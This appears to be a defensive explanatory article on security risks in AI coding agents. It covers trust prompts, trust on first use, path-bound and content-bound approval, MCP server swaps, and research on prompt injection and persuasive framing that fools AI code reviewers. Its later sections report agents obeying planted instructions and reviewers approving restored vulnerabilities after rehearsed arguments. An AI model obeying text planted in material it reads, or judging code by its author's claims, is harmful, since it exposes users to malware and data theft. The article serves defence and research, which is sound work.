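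According to Anthropic's change log, on November 9, 2026, Claude Code on Windows began skipping `PATH` entries relative to the current folder when it looks for programs such as Git. Datadog Security Labs' test used an entry of this kind, but with Unix-style paths. The change log lists the change only for Windows, so it may not protect users on other systems.

Datadog Security Labs recommends treating the decision to trust a project like the decision to run its setup script. This is good advice, but the developer still has to trust the project before the agent can help decide whether to trust it.

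### Attackers who rely on the click

Contagious Interview shows that criminals use this kind of prompt in practice. Microsoft describes infections through the trust prompt in VS Code and through a malicious package that victims run themselves as part of the test. Candidates want the job and are often short of time, so they have reason to do what the recruiter asks. The backdoors can record keystrokes, take screenshots, copy the clipboard and steal files.

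Trend Micro's *Void Dokkaebi Uses Fake Job Interview Lure to Spread Malware* describes how the campaign can also spread through infected developers, whose own repositories carry the malware to others. By late March 2026, Trend Micro had identified more than 750 infected repositories and over 500 malicious VS Code task files, according to VPN Central's *Void Dokkaebi uses fake job interviews to spread malware through code repositories*. A developer may therefore find a malicious task in a colleague's project and honestly answer yes to "do you trust the authors?" The counts don't measure how many people opened the repositories or clicked the button.

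Microsoft has since made the click less dangerous. VPN Central's *North Korean hackers abuse VS Code auto-run tasks to push StoatWaffle malware* reports that VS Code 1.109, from January 2026, turned automatic tasks off by default. With that default, trusting the folder shouldn't be enough to start the task. An attacker can still ask the candidate to install the project's dependencies, which would have been enough in Imankulov's case.

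These attacks used an editor's trust prompt, and TrustFall and the Datadog Security Labs tests were research demonstrations. But attackers have also begun to run code when an agent starts. Datadog Security Labs cites three malicious packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever someone reopened an affected project.

### Keeping the material out of the decision

GitHub classified the skipped-dialog flaw as "Reliance on Untrusted Inputs in a Security Decision". The corresponding design rule is that the decision to trust material must not depend on anything the material supplies. A harness that follows this rule would keep its record of approvals outside the repository, as Claude Code does by storing it in the user's home directory. Until the user decides, it would read only user and organisation settings and get the folder's location from the operating system. It also wouldn't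 run Git or any other program that takes instructions from files in the folder during that time. If there were nobody to ask, it would treat the folder as untrusted.

Claude Code has a local settings file for each project, which it treats as the user's own unless the file is part of the repository's version history. Checking this requires running Git, but running Git in an untrusted folder was itself one of the earlier problems. In most folders, Claude Code now waits for the trust dialog before applying the file's approvals. Before version 2.1.207, it applied approvals from a file outside the version history even if the user had never trusted the folder.

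The rule applies to later decisions too. In TrustFall, the attacker's files didn't affect the folder prompt, but one of them contained a setting that approved starting the server. Adversa AI recommends accepting such approvals only from settings outside the project. Letting a project reduce its own access is much safer. Claude Code rejects a server if any settings file blocks it, including the repository's, and an attacker gains little from blocking one.

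A prompt has to display some information from the material, or the user would have nothing to judge. The harness should treat that information as a claim by the material's author and show enough to check it, such as the full command as well as the server's name. Even then, the user may not see the whole command. In a related attack that Adversa AI calls DeepJack, Cursor's dialog for installing an MCP server included the command, but part of it scrolled out of view before the user approved it.

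The rule wouldn't have stopped the altered `PATH` in Datadog Security Labs' test, because the user had decided freely before the settings took effect. Preventing that would require a narrower permission that lets the agent read the project without letting the project's settings determine which programs run.

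## What trust on first use protects and what it misses

Trust usually lasts beyond the session in which the user grants it. Gemini CLI, for instance, saves its list of trusted and untrusted folders in the user's home directory. Someone who trusts a project when they join a team may never see the trust prompt again, even though their colleagues change the project every day.

Software saved users' trust decisions long before coding agents existed. The best-known example is SSH, the usual program for logging in to a remote computer, which relies on trust on first use (TOFU). The user accepts something unverified at first contact, and the software saves it and warns the user if it later changes. TOFU has worked well for SSH, but mostly for reasons that don't apply to a stranger's repository.

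### How SSH remembers a server

When a developer connects to a server over SSH, the server sends a public key and proves that it holds the matching private key. This doesn't prove that the server is the one the developer wanted. Someone on the same wireless network could intercept the connection, send their own key, and relay messages between the developer and the real server while reading or changing them. This is called a man-in-the-middle attack.

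To guard against this, the SSH program on the developer's machine keeps a file of server names and keys. If the file has no key for the server, SSH prompts the developer to accept or reject the server's key, and stores it if they accept. On later connections, SSH compares the server's key with the stored one. If they match, it continues without a prompt. If they differ, it warns of a possible attack, and some versions end the connection.

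Pham and Aura, in *Security Analysis of Leap-of-Faith Protocols*, explain that this method is secure only if no attacker is present at first contact. Otherwise, the attacker can get their own key stored under the server's name. The developer should still find out eventually, because the real server's key will trigger a warning once the attacker stops intercepting the connection.

A careful user can avoid this risk by checking the first key with the server's administrator, for instance by phone. Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig wrote in *Perspectives* (2008) that users often skip this check and assume that nobody is attacking. Pham and Aura say that most users don't verify the certificates that come with a browser or operating system either. Neither paper measured how often people check, so these are expert impressions, but they're plausible because checking takes effort and the first connection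 is nearly always fine.

### A toy model of the benefit

A toy model with made-up numbers shows how much remembering the key can help. Suppose a developer connects to the same server 100 times, and each time there is an independent 1% chance that an attacker is intercepting the connection.

If the developer's software remembers no keys and accepts any key, an attack on any of the 100 connections will succeed. The chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. With TOFU, an attacker has to intercept the first connection, so the risk is 1%, assuming the developer notices and heeds every later warning. If they instead accept a proportion *a* of the false keys that trigger a warning, the risk is 1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.01*a*)^99.

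| False keys accepted despite a warning | Chance of at least one successful attack |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Half | 40% |
| All | 63% |

Most of the benefit therefore depends on what people do when they see a warning. Wendlandt and colleagues point out that a user who assumes every changed key is legitimate gets no protection from the comparison.

The warnings are also hard to judge. When a server replaces a lost private key, its users see the same warning they would see in an attack. Pham and Aura add that an administrator who publicly announces a new key also tells attackers when users will be ready to accept an unfamiliar one. They suggest that the administrator give users a secret word over the phone, which the server would require before letting them connect again. Users would then have to contact the administrator instead of just clicking "OK".

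### Why the gamble works for SSH

Pham and Aura asked whether TOFU would work as well in other protocols as it does in SSH. They concluded that SSH has several advantages that are easy to lose.

In SSH, the user's machine always starts the connection, and only that machine accepts an unverified key. An attacker has to wait for a first connection and be on its route. They also can't easily identify first connections, which look the same to an eavesdropper as later ones. Attacking every connection would trigger warnings for everyone who already had the server's key. Laptops have usually stored the keys they need before their owners take them onto risky networks.

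Web browsers do worse because people visit many sites and so make many first contacts. When Pham and Aura wrote, Chrome also accepted an unverified certificate for only one session by default, so every new session was a first contact again. The Host Identity Protocol, which gives each computer a cryptographic identity, revealed first contacts to eavesdroppers, because a computer that didn't yet have the other side's identity left a field empty.

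Better Than Nothing Security, a proposal for encrypting ordinary internet traffic, seemed to let both computers accept unverified keys, whichever one started the connection. An attacker could then connect to a victim and get the attacker's key stored under the name of a server the victim hadn't used yet. Pham and Aura therefore recommend that a computer accept an unverified key only when it starts the connection itself. They warn that an attacker may still be able to make a computer start the connection, for example by getting a file server to connect back to the attacker.

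### Asking other observers about a key

Wendlandt and colleagues tried to make the first contact less risky with Perspectives, a system that uses servers called notaries in different parts of the internet. The notaries regularly connect to SSH servers and websites and record the key each one presents. When a user's machine receives a key it hasn't stored, it queries several notaries for the keys they have recorded.

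The design assumes that an attacker can fool some observers for a long time, or all of them briefly, but not all of them for long. The user's software therefore checks both how many notaries report a key and for how long. A key has quorum if at least *q* of the *n* notaries currently report it, and its quorum duration is how long it has had quorum without interruption. One example policy in the paper requires three-quarters of the notaries to have seen the key for at least a day. Stricter settings catch more attacks but reject more honest servers, such as new ones and those that have just changed their keys.

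The researchers compared the system with plain TOFU for a user who has no stored key, or who accepts a changed one without checking.

| What the attacker controls | Plain TOFU | Perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| The user's local connection | The attack succeeds | The notaries report a different key |
| The server's connection | The attack succeeds | The user is safe if the attack is shorter than the required duration |
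| The user's connection and fewer than *q* notaries | The attack succeeds | The false key can't reach quorum |
| The user's connection and at least *q* notaries | The attack succeeds | The required duration still protects the user, unless the attacker also controls enough of the servers that keep copies of the notaries' records |

These results come from reasoning about the design, since the team didn't count real attacks. The team did build a working notary, without the extra copies of records, and used a modified SSH program at its university for nearly a year with negligible added delay. They found the system valuable when logging in to a new server over public wireless and when a known server changed its key. In a benchmark, one machine could check 195 servers a second, or about 8.4 million a day at half load. This makes the idea look practical, although the test provides little evidence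 of how ordinary users would respond to the system's warnings.

### When the author is the attacker

TOFU can show that something is the same as before, but not that it was ever safe. SSH users have usually already decided to use a particular server, and they need to know whether they have reached it and whether it is the same one as last time. The developer with the take-home test has almost certainly received the repository the recruiter meant to send, but the danger is in its contents.

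TOFU also assumes that the attacker is probably absent at first contact. If a repository is malicious from the beginning, its author has prepared everything the developer sees then. The toy model's independent 1% chances no longer apply, because the same author is behind all 100 contacts. With or without memory, the risk equals the chance that the author is malicious, which might be 1%, or 50% if the recruiter seems suspicious enough.

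Trust on first use also gives no late warning here. In SSH, a user who first connected to an impostor sees a different key when they eventually reach the real server. A malicious repository has no genuine counterpart that could later expose it. Its files can stay the same for years, and software that checks only for changes will never flag them.

The recruiter also chooses when the first contact happens. The developer appears to start the exchange because their machine downloads the repository, but the recruiter's message prompted the download. This is much like the hidden trigger that Pham and Aura warn about. An SSH attacker has to wait for a new user, whereas a fake recruiter can create a new first contact with each message they send.

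More observers wouldn't solve this. If notaries recorded repositories instead of keys, they would all see the same malicious files and report a quorum. A repository that had been online for months would also pass the duration test. Notaries could reveal that a site was serving one developer a different version, but Contagious Interview attackers can put their code in a public repository that looks the same to everyone.

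TOFU is more useful for a project that contained nothing malicious when the user approved it. The attacker was absent at first contact, as TOFU assumes, and software could detect a later malicious change by comparing the files with the approved version. Several coding agents store the approval but don't make this comparison.

### Trusting a location or trusting its contents

Path-bound trust attaches the user's approval to a folder's location, while content-bound trust attaches it to a fingerprint of the approved files. A path-bound agent is like an SSH program that stores the server's name but accepts any key. Path-bound trust protects the user from folders they have never approved, but not from changes to a folder they have approved. It has other weaknesses, such as the flaw in which a repository could claim a path the user already trusted.

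In the toy model, suppose a team makes 100 updates to an honest project, each with a 1% chance of adding malicious configuration. Under path-bound trust, the chance that malicious configuration loads at least once is about 63%. If the agent checked the contents and the user refused every malicious change, the risk from these updates would be zero. Most real projects presumably face much lower odds per update, but can receive thousands of updates.

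Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* describes this weakness in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. A developer trusts a project whose configuration is harmless. Later, an attacker changes the configuration through an ordinary update, perhaps using a colleague's stolen GitHub token or a pull request (a proposed change) that looks routine. When the developer downloads the update and opens the agent, the agent starts the attacker's program without asking again. Security engineers call this pattern time-of-check to time-of-use, because the program checks something once and uses it later, when it may have changed.

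In Mindgard's Claude Code example, the project already had an approved MCP server called `project-tools`. The attacker kept the name but replaced the command with one that downloaded and ran a script. Mindgard found nine other ways to exploit the same gap in Claude Code. Some ran code, and others leaked data or injected instructions. In Codex, a changed project file could add a server and affect the sandbox, approval rules and choice of model provider. Gemini CLI didn't ask again when a trusted project's MCP servers changed.

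In *MCP Config Swap*, Belt found that Claude Code versions 2.1.34 and 2.1.63 displayed an MCP server's command and arguments when asking the user to approve it for a project, but saved only the server's name. Belt approved a harmless server called `helper`, replaced its command with a different script, and restarted Claude Code. The new script ran without a prompt because the saved approval covered any server called `helper`.

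The code editor Cursor had the same flaw, which Check Point Research published in August 2025 under the name MCPoison. According to Mindgard, the flaw was rated 7.2 out of 10 for severity, and Cursor released a fix 13 days after learning of it. Cursor now requires users to approve a changed server. VS Code also asks users to confirm that they trust an MCP server when its workspace configuration changes.

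### Why the vendors declined to ask again

Mindgard reported its findings to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in February 2026. None disputed the behaviour, but all three closed the reports without treating it as a security flaw. Google said the behaviour was intended, because trust applies to the folder.

Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace includes trusting the repository's future contents, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch bad changes. It gave Belt a similar answer, adding that an attacker who can change a project's MCP file already has a lot of trust in that project.

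Anthropic has a point, because someone who can change the MCP file can often change the tests too, and a developer who downloads the update and runs the tests will run the attacker's code with or without an agent. But developers also use agents to inspect changes before running anything. Suppose a maintainer trusted their own project's folder years ago and now downloads a stranger's pull request into it to ask the agent whether it is safe. With path-bound trust, the stranger's configuration could start a program before the agent has read any of the change. The maintainer was not careless by the standards of code review, because they were trying to review the change before running it.

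Mindgard argues that code review is a weak defence here. A reviewer could easily miss one word changing from `npx` to `bash` in a pull request with 40 files, and might not know that the agent runs that line when it starts. GitHub is more cautious about a similar risk in its own automation. It may require a maintainer's approval before running jobs for an outsider's pull request, and it tells maintainers to look especially carefully at changes to the files that define those jobs.

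Mindgard also objects that the trust dialogs don't tell users they are approving all future changes, including those by people who haven't joined the project yet. Users can't limit this approval to certain contributors or to changes made before a certain date. The objection extends Adversa AI's complaint about informed consent to future versions of the project.

OpenAI's main objection was approval fatigue, in which users stop reading prompts after seeing too many. It also worried that developers using several tools would get overlapping prompts about the same change. Mindgard accepts that the overlap is a real problem, but says that projects rarely change their MCP servers or hooks, so most users would see no extra prompts in an ordinary week. Mindgard gives no measurements, but its claim is probably right for settled projects and less likely to be right for teams that are still building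 their own tools.

Users tired of prompts would accept more malicious changes, which corresponds to the lower rows of the first table. Even if they accepted half of them, the risk would still be lower than if the agent never asked. However, the toy model leaves out the possibility that the extra prompts might make people less careful with other prompts. The best response is for the agent to ask only when something that can run code has changed, and to show the user exactly what changed.

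### Fingerprint, compare, show, ask

Mindgard proposes a procedure for content-bound trust that works roughly as follows.

1. When the user approves a project, the harness computes a fingerprint of each configuration file that can run code, and of the files it refers to. The fingerprint is a short value, calculated with a standard function such as SHA-256, that in practice changes if anything in the file changes.
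2. The harness saves the fingerprints with the trust grant.
3. At the start of each session, it computes them again and compares.
4. If anything differs, it pauses before loading the configuration. It shows the user the old and new versions, any added or deleted files, and who made the change.
5. If the user approves, the harness saves the new fingerprints. If not, it doesn't run the changed configuration.

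The fourth step, unlike SSH, shows users a change they can interpret. A developer who sees `npx` become `bash` has a reason to investigate, while an SSH user sees only that one string of meaningless characters has replaced another. The name attached to the change is less reliable, since Git lets people enter any author name.

Deciding which files to fingerprint is harder. If the fingerprint covers the whole repository, every edit will trigger a prompt, and users will soon stop reading the prompts. If it covers only the configuration, an attacker can change a script that the configuration runs.

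According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex records trust against a fingerprint of each hook's definition and skips new or changed hooks until the user reviews them. Datadog Security Labs points out that the definition includes the command but not the contents of any script the command runs. For example, a hook might tell Python to run `pre_tool_use_policy.py` from the project's `.codex/hooks` folder. An attacker who rewrites that file leaves the hook's definition unchanged, so Codex doesn't ask the user to review the hook again. Several example hooks in OpenAI's documentation call scripts in the repository this way, so this is probably common.

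Mindgard's proposal would include the script in the fingerprint. But scripts can load other scripts, install packages or run the project's tests, so following every reference could bring in most of the repository. A practical harness would have to stop somewhere, so it could automatically follow only direct references and run the hook in a sandbox to limit the damage from anything it missed.

Belt suggests a smaller fix for MCP servers, which is to fingerprint the command, its arguments, environment variables, web address and connection type. This would have caught the swapped `helper` script, because the command changed. It might not catch another attack Belt describes, in which the configuration tells `npx` to run a package and the attacker publishes a malicious new version of it. If the project didn't name an exact version, `npx` could run the new one without any change to the command.

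### What the vendors have changed since

OpenAI has partly addressed this problem. According to Datadog Security Labs, Codex began fingerprinting hooks in version 0.129.0 and added a full review screen at start-up in version 0.131.0. OpenAI evidently decided that the extra prompts were worthwhile for hooks. As of August 2026, though, the review still left out a project's MCP servers, so an attacker who can edit the project could add a server instead of a hook. Mindgard reported that Codex already calculated a fingerprint of the project's configuration, so OpenAI had much of what it needed to cover MCP servers too.

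Gemini CLI also treats hooks separately. Google's *Gemini CLI hooks* says the program fingerprints a project's hooks and warns the user before running one whose name or command has changed, for instance after an update from Git. Google declined to add a similar check for changed MCP servers, which can also run code.

Anthropic has made it harder for a newly cloned repository to approve its own MCP servers, but this protects the first approval and doesn't require a new one when an approved server changes. Its change log for October 30 to November 10, 2026, doesn't list such a requirement, but it does list a related safeguard for a feature that lets users start Claude Code sessions remotely with a chosen settings file. If that file changes, no new session will start until the user restarts the feature. A similar rule for project servers would stop the attacks that Mindgard and Belt demonstrated.

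Users can also clear a project's server approvals with the command `claude mcp reset-project-choices`, according to Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*. Running it after an update that changes the MCP file should bring back the approval prompt in an ordinary interactive session. But this only helps developers who notice that the file has changed.

### Servers that change while their configuration stays the same

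An MCP server can change even if nobody edits the repository. Anthropic explains that a server can notify Claude Code during a session that its list of tools has changed, and Claude Code then fetches the new list automatically. The tool descriptions the model reads may therefore differ from those the server offered when the user approved it.

Pinning can catch such changes. The user's software saves an approved version and rejects any other until the user approves it. Trail of Bits offers a free program, mcp-context-protector, that does this for MCP. It sits between the agent and the server, records the server's configuration and tool descriptions at first use, and requires manual approval for updates.

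Pinning has the same weakness at first contact as SSH. If a tool description contains a prompt injection from the beginning, the pinning program will preserve it. The user could read the description before approving it, but Trail of Bits notes that attackers can use terminal control codes to hide text from a person while leaving it visible to the model. Its program replaces these codes with visible markers, which gives the user a better chance of noticing the attack.

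A server can also change its behavior without changing its descriptions. A document search tool might return accurate results for a month and then start adding instructions for the agent. Pinning the description wouldn't detect this, so mcp-context-protector can also scan responses and hold back suspicious ones for review. Users who run the server on their own machine can at least pin the program's version and fingerprint its files. With a remote server, the operator can replace the program at any time, and the user has no files to compare.

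## How material can steer the assistant that judges it

Users can detect changes to material with pinning and fingerprints, but someone still has to judge whether the first version was safe. Suppose the developer with the take-home test has got past the permission circle, and their agent runs with the project's configuration switched off. The agent still has to read the recruiter's files, and the evidence circle begins with the first file it opens.

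### Why reading is already exposure

The agent has to read a file before judging it, and the developer's question ends up in the same text as the recruiter's files. The question might be ten words long, while the files can run to thousands of lines.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) treats an AI reviewer as a function f(C, S), where S is the code and C is everything around it, such as the instructions, the author's name and earlier scan results. The function returns 1 for "vulnerable" and 0 for "safe". Changing C alone shouldn't change the verdict. In the take-home test, a stranger wrote S and could have written nearly all of C except the question.

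An author who wants an agent to wrongly judge material safe can embed an instruction in it, such as a hidden line telling the agent to report no problems. The developer may never find out, because users mostly see only an agent's final answer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) make this point in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, their report on a large public competition.

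Material can also steer the assistant through persuasive framing, in which documentation or comments argue that dangerous-looking code is harmless. This text contains no instructions, so a filter that looks for them may miss it. The author can also put the harmful part where reviewers seldom look, such as inside image files.

Isolating the model that does the reading would limit the damage it could cause, but its verdict would still depend on the author's text.

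### Code described as secure

*When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) measured how much framing matters, using 497 files from open-source projects. Of these, 247 contained a known vulnerability and 250 were fixed versions. The typical fix changed only five lines, so the two versions were often nearly identical.

The researchers showed every file to six models with five prompts, making 14,910 queries. One prompt was neutral, and the other four suggested, either weakly or strongly, that the code was vulnerable or that it was secure. The table compares the neutral prompt with the one that strongly suggested the code was secure.

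| Model | Vulnerable files flagged, neutral | Vulnerable files flagged, "secure" | Fixed files flagged, neutral | Fixed files flagged, "secure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% | 2.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% | 66.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% | 5.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% | 54.9% |
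| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 71.2% |

GPT-4o-mini went from flagging 240 of the 247 vulnerable files to flagging 9. Every other model also missed more files, although the increase for Claude Opus 4.5 was small enough to be due to chance. A weak suggestion that the code was secure significantly reduced detection only for GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The neutral scores look much less impressive alongside the results for fixed files. GPT-4o-mini flagged almost as many fixed files as vulnerable ones, so it could barely tell them apart even without the misleading prompt. The researchers checked 240 of these alarms on fixed files by hand and found that a quarter pointed to other, genuine bugs. Even when the models correctly flagged a vulnerable file under the neutral prompt, all but Opus 4.5 usually cited the wrong problem.

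Reassurance, then, mainly made most of these models less willing to report a vulnerability. Sonnet 4.5 is a partial exception, because the gap between vulnerable and fixed files widened after the reassurance. It still missed a quarter of the vulnerable files, which is the error that would hurt the developer.

Shahriar and colleagues found a similar change in willingness across eight models when they varied the wording of the task, the author's reputation and the result of an earlier scan. The average gap between reassuring and alarming versions was 33.2% for wording, 23.5% for the earlier scan and 18.4% for reputation. A line in the documentation about a clean audit could affect an assistant's judgement, although some models shifted the opposite way in response to reputations and earlier results. Judgements about vulnerabilities that a model can find only by reasoning about the code were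 generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible as judgements about those with a recognisable pattern.

### Getting known vulnerabilities past real reviewers

In the 14,910 queries, Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote the framing into the prompt, which a stranger usually can't do. They therefore ran a second experiment using only text that an outside contributor controls: the pull request description, the commit message (a note saved with the change) and the code comments.

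They chose 33 known vulnerabilities from 20 open-source projects and prepared changes that undid the fixes. They sent 17 to Claude Code, using each project's own review instructions, and 16 to CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. They did all of this on private copies of the projects. The setting should favour the reviewer, because the project's history contains the original fix.

When the changes came without any persuasion, Claude Code rejected 16 of the 17 it reviewed, and CodeRabbit rejected 13 of 16. The change that Claude Code accepted restored a vulnerability that affected only setups the project didn't recommend. CodeRabbit accepted three because of a bug in its review system.

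The researchers first tried stock phrases that appealed to authority, declared the code correct or misdescribed its purpose. They tested eight combinations on each vulnerability, 264 in total. Only one previously rejected change was accepted, and CodeRabbit rejected it in all five repeats. Claude Code commented on one attempt that "security engineers would not need to assert their credentials in code comments." A misleading description even made Claude Code reject the change it had accepted without one.

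This seems to conflict with the results of Shahriar and colleagues, who used forged commit details and a fake scan report to hide up to 97% of the vulnerabilities the model had previously detected. Telling the model to ignore everything except the code didn't stop their attack. But they used a simulated scanner, while Claude Code could search the project and compare the author's claims with the code, which may explain much of the difference.

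Alexopoulos and colleagues then had a language model write a specific argument for each change. Claude Code accepted 8 of 17 on the first attempt, and CodeRabbit accepted 7 of 16. When a reviewer rejected a change, the attacking model read the review and revised its argument, for up to ten rounds. Claude Code eventually accepted all 17, 13 of them within two rounds and the rest within four. CodeRabbit eventually accepted 15 of 16. Each round cost less than $2 on average.

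The total of 32 out of 33 includes the four changes that had passed without persuasion. The reviewers had originally rejected the other 29, and they accepted 28 of those after refinement.

One of the arguments was a false formal proof that bypassing a project's access controls was "mathematically impossible", and Claude Code rated the change's security 10 out of 10. In another case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a safety function and found its name in a comment that the attacker had planted. A text search that doesn't distinguish comments from working code can therefore be as easy to mislead as a model.

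The one failure involved `eval()`, a function that runs text as code. CodeRabbit flagged it in every round, whatever the description said. A fixed rule about dangerous functions is crude and will flag some honest projects, but an author can't avoid the flag by writing a reassuring description.

### Removing the author's explanation

The researchers also tested the successful changes with some or all of the author's explanations removed.

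| What the reviewer received | Accepted by Claude Code, of 17 | Accepted by CodeRabbit, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| The change without persuasion | 1 | 3 |
| The change with refined explanations | 17 | 15 |
| Description removed | 5 | 11 |
| Description and commit message removed | 1 | 4 |
| Description and comments removed | 1 | 4 |
| All three removed | 1 | 3 |

Removing the description, commit message and comments restored detection in all 28 cases where persuasion had changed the result. Removing only the description worked much better for Claude Code than for CodeRabbit. The commit message or comments alone could still mislead CodeRabbit, so a partial clean-up may leave enough text for the attack to work.

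The developer could apply this idea by having an ordinary program strip the documentation and comments before the agent reads the code. The agent could record its findings before comparing them with the removed text. This should help, but it's harder with a whole repository than with a small change to a trusted project. The recruiter also chose the file names, function names and text inside the program, and removing all of those would make the code very hard to understand. At best, redaction makes the reviewer as good at finding problems as it would be without the persuasion.

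### The attacker can rehearse

The attacker can test the material on a copy of the reviewer as often as they like, while the real reviewer sees only the version that passed. To check whether repeated attempts alone could explain the attack's success, Alexopoulos and colleagues resubmitted the rejected, unpersuasive changes ten times each. Claude Code accepted them in 7 of 160 reviews, and CodeRabbit in 11 of 130.

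They also generated ten new explanations for each of the 17 changes that had needed refinement, this time without showing the attacking model any reviews. Claude Code accepted 13 of 90 and CodeRabbit 3 of 80. None of the accepted versions passed all five repeat reviews. The attack's success therefore depended much more on feedback from the reviews than on repeated attempts.

Refined versions passed more reliably. Once one had passed, Claude Code accepted it in 76% of repeat reviews and CodeRabbit in 66%. These rates matter more to someone facing a rehearsed attack, because the attacker has already discarded the failed attempts. The reviewer can't know how many attempts failed.

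Rehearsal is especially useful to the fake recruiters because they can send the same repository to many candidates, so a few dollars spent on testing may help them attack every candidate. The developer can ask a second agent to check the repository, but the attacker may have tested it against that agent too.

The experiment gave the attacker some advantages. The attacker used the same model as the Claude Code reviewer and knew the project's review instructions, which open-source projects often publish. A recruiter may not know which agent the developer uses or what the developer will ask it. The researchers also didn't test human reviewers, whom they expected to find the long arguments suspicious.

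Many attacks work on more than one agent, so keeping the choice of agent secret offers limited protection. In its account of a public attack competition, the US standards agency NIST reports that attacks developed against more robust models were particularly likely to work on less robust ones, but not the other way around. An attacker who doesn't know which agent the developer uses can therefore develop attacks against the most robust one available.

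### Whole repositories that hide malicious code

In *Trojan Horse*, Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026) automated this kind of rehearsal for whole repositories. Their system added harmful code to working open-source projects, tested the result on a coding agent and revised the attack after failures. It succeeded in 384 of 536 cases, or about 72%.

| Harm | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Stealing data | 56% |
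| Destroying files | 55% |
| Changing security-sensitive information | 79% |
| Planting a backdoor | 96% |

Claude Code was the most resistant of the four harnesses in this test. Attacks succeeded against it 65% of the time, compared with 73% to 75% for the other three. Rehearsal again made a large difference. When the researchers made a single attempt on DeepSeek's agent without studying the project or the agent, they stole data in 2.9% of cases and never destroyed files. With the full system, they stole data in 76.5% of cases and destroyed files in 44.1%.

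The researchers turned the 384 successful repositories into a benchmark and ran it on four harnesses and 12 models. Repositories designed to steal data worked on agents other than the original target 59% of the time. The rate was 63% for destroying files, 44% for changing information and 36% for planting backdoors. Data-stealing repositories made to fool Claude Code worked on the other three agents 78.6% of the time, while those made for the other agents worked on Claude Code 32.3% of the time. This fits NIST's observation about robust models.

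Changing the model affected the average success rate more than changing the harness. Switching models within the same harness moved the rate by 22 to 31 percentage points, while switching harnesses with the same model moved it by at most 9.1. Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code failed on 25.5% of the benchmark's repositories, compared with 63.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. A better model therefore seems worth using, although a 25.5% failure rate is still high.

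These agents were doing ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs and setting up projects, not dedicated security reviews, which would presumably catch more. The benchmark also contains only repositories that had already fooled at least one agent. For both reasons, 25.5% is not the chance that Opus 5 will call a malicious repository safe. The results do show that when an agent finishes an ordinary task without mentioning a problem, that is weak evidence that the repository is safe.

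### How the question and the location change the result

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what the user asks the agent to do. In 20 real repositories, they planted code that tried to send a secret to a test server, and they ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times.

| Request | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% |
| Set up the project | 24.9% |
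| Add a feature | 14.8% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% |

Agents that had opened the malicious file warned the user 35.7% of the time during setup, but only 11.3% of the time when running tests. The researchers suggest that an agent setting up a project inspects the configuration, while one running tests treats the test files as something to execute. The comparison isn't completely fair because the harmful code was in a configuration file for setup and in a test file for the other tasks. Still, the result is worrying for take-home tests, since the backdoor in Imankulov's repository was disguised as a test suite.

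The wording of the request mattered less than the task. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, but this is not a good reason to write them, because the agent apparently did less work and sometimes stopped before reaching the harmful code. Attacks succeeded slightly more often when requests were full of typing errors, but the difference could have been due to chance.

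Adding security rules produced more warnings but did not reliably reduce successful attacks, often because the warnings came too late. It seems better for the developer to ask for a safety review before asking the agent to run anything than to ask it to run the tests and mention anything odd.

Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, studied the placement of injected text. They asked the agent to explain what the code in each of 100 small repositories did and how it was organised, much as a cautious developer might. The planted instruction told the agent to run a harmless script. They tested only one model, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, so the patterns are more useful than the exact rates.

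When the instruction was at the start of the README, the agent obeyed it in 44.0% of sessions with the least modular repositories and 26.5% with the most modular ones, whose code is divided into more separate parts. When the researchers put the instruction in source files instead, the agent obeyed it in 38% of sessions at two folders deep and 8.5% at four, partly because it opened fewer of the deeper files. An agent that doesn't open a file avoids any instruction in it, but also can't report a backdoor there.

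A plain instruction worked best at the start of the README, while one that imitated the format of the model's system messages worked best at the end. Checking only the first page of a file would therefore miss some of the more effective attacks.

Day and colleagues also added a rule to `AGENTS.md` against running scripts found in the repository, which cut successful attacks from 25.7% to 10.2%. A hostile author wouldn't include such a rule, but the developer could put it in their own request. Adding "prompt_injection_testing_" to the folder's name had no significant effect, and outputs that mentioned the name treated it as a description of the project's purpose.

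### Hidden instructions in scientific papers

Some researchers have hidden instructions in their papers in case a reviewer uses AI, for example in tiny white text that a person won't notice. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested this with 1,000 AI-written reviews of papers from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Very simple hidden instructions raised the share of reviews recommending acceptance to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended accepting more than 95% of the papers even without hidden text.

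*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports that such manipulation can raise average scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in the author's own test, the hidden text had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. This suggests asking an agent to find the most suspicious parts of a repository rather than to confirm that the repository is safe. Changes in wording can also produce more false alarms, so the developer would need to check whatever the agent finds.

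*Publish to Perish* (2025) found no clear effect when it added a hidden instruction to two rejected ICLR papers and had GPT-4o review them five times. GPT-4o had given the unaltered papers average scores of 8.3 and 8, which left little room for the scores to rise. It also listed weaknesses even though the hidden text told it not to. This was a very small test of a crude instruction, so it doesn't contradict Keuper's result.

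High starting scores are still a problem in *Beyond Imitation* (2026), where AI reviewers scored a set of rejected ICLR papers above the borderline for acceptance before the researchers added any hidden text. This may be partly because authors had improved the papers before posting them online.

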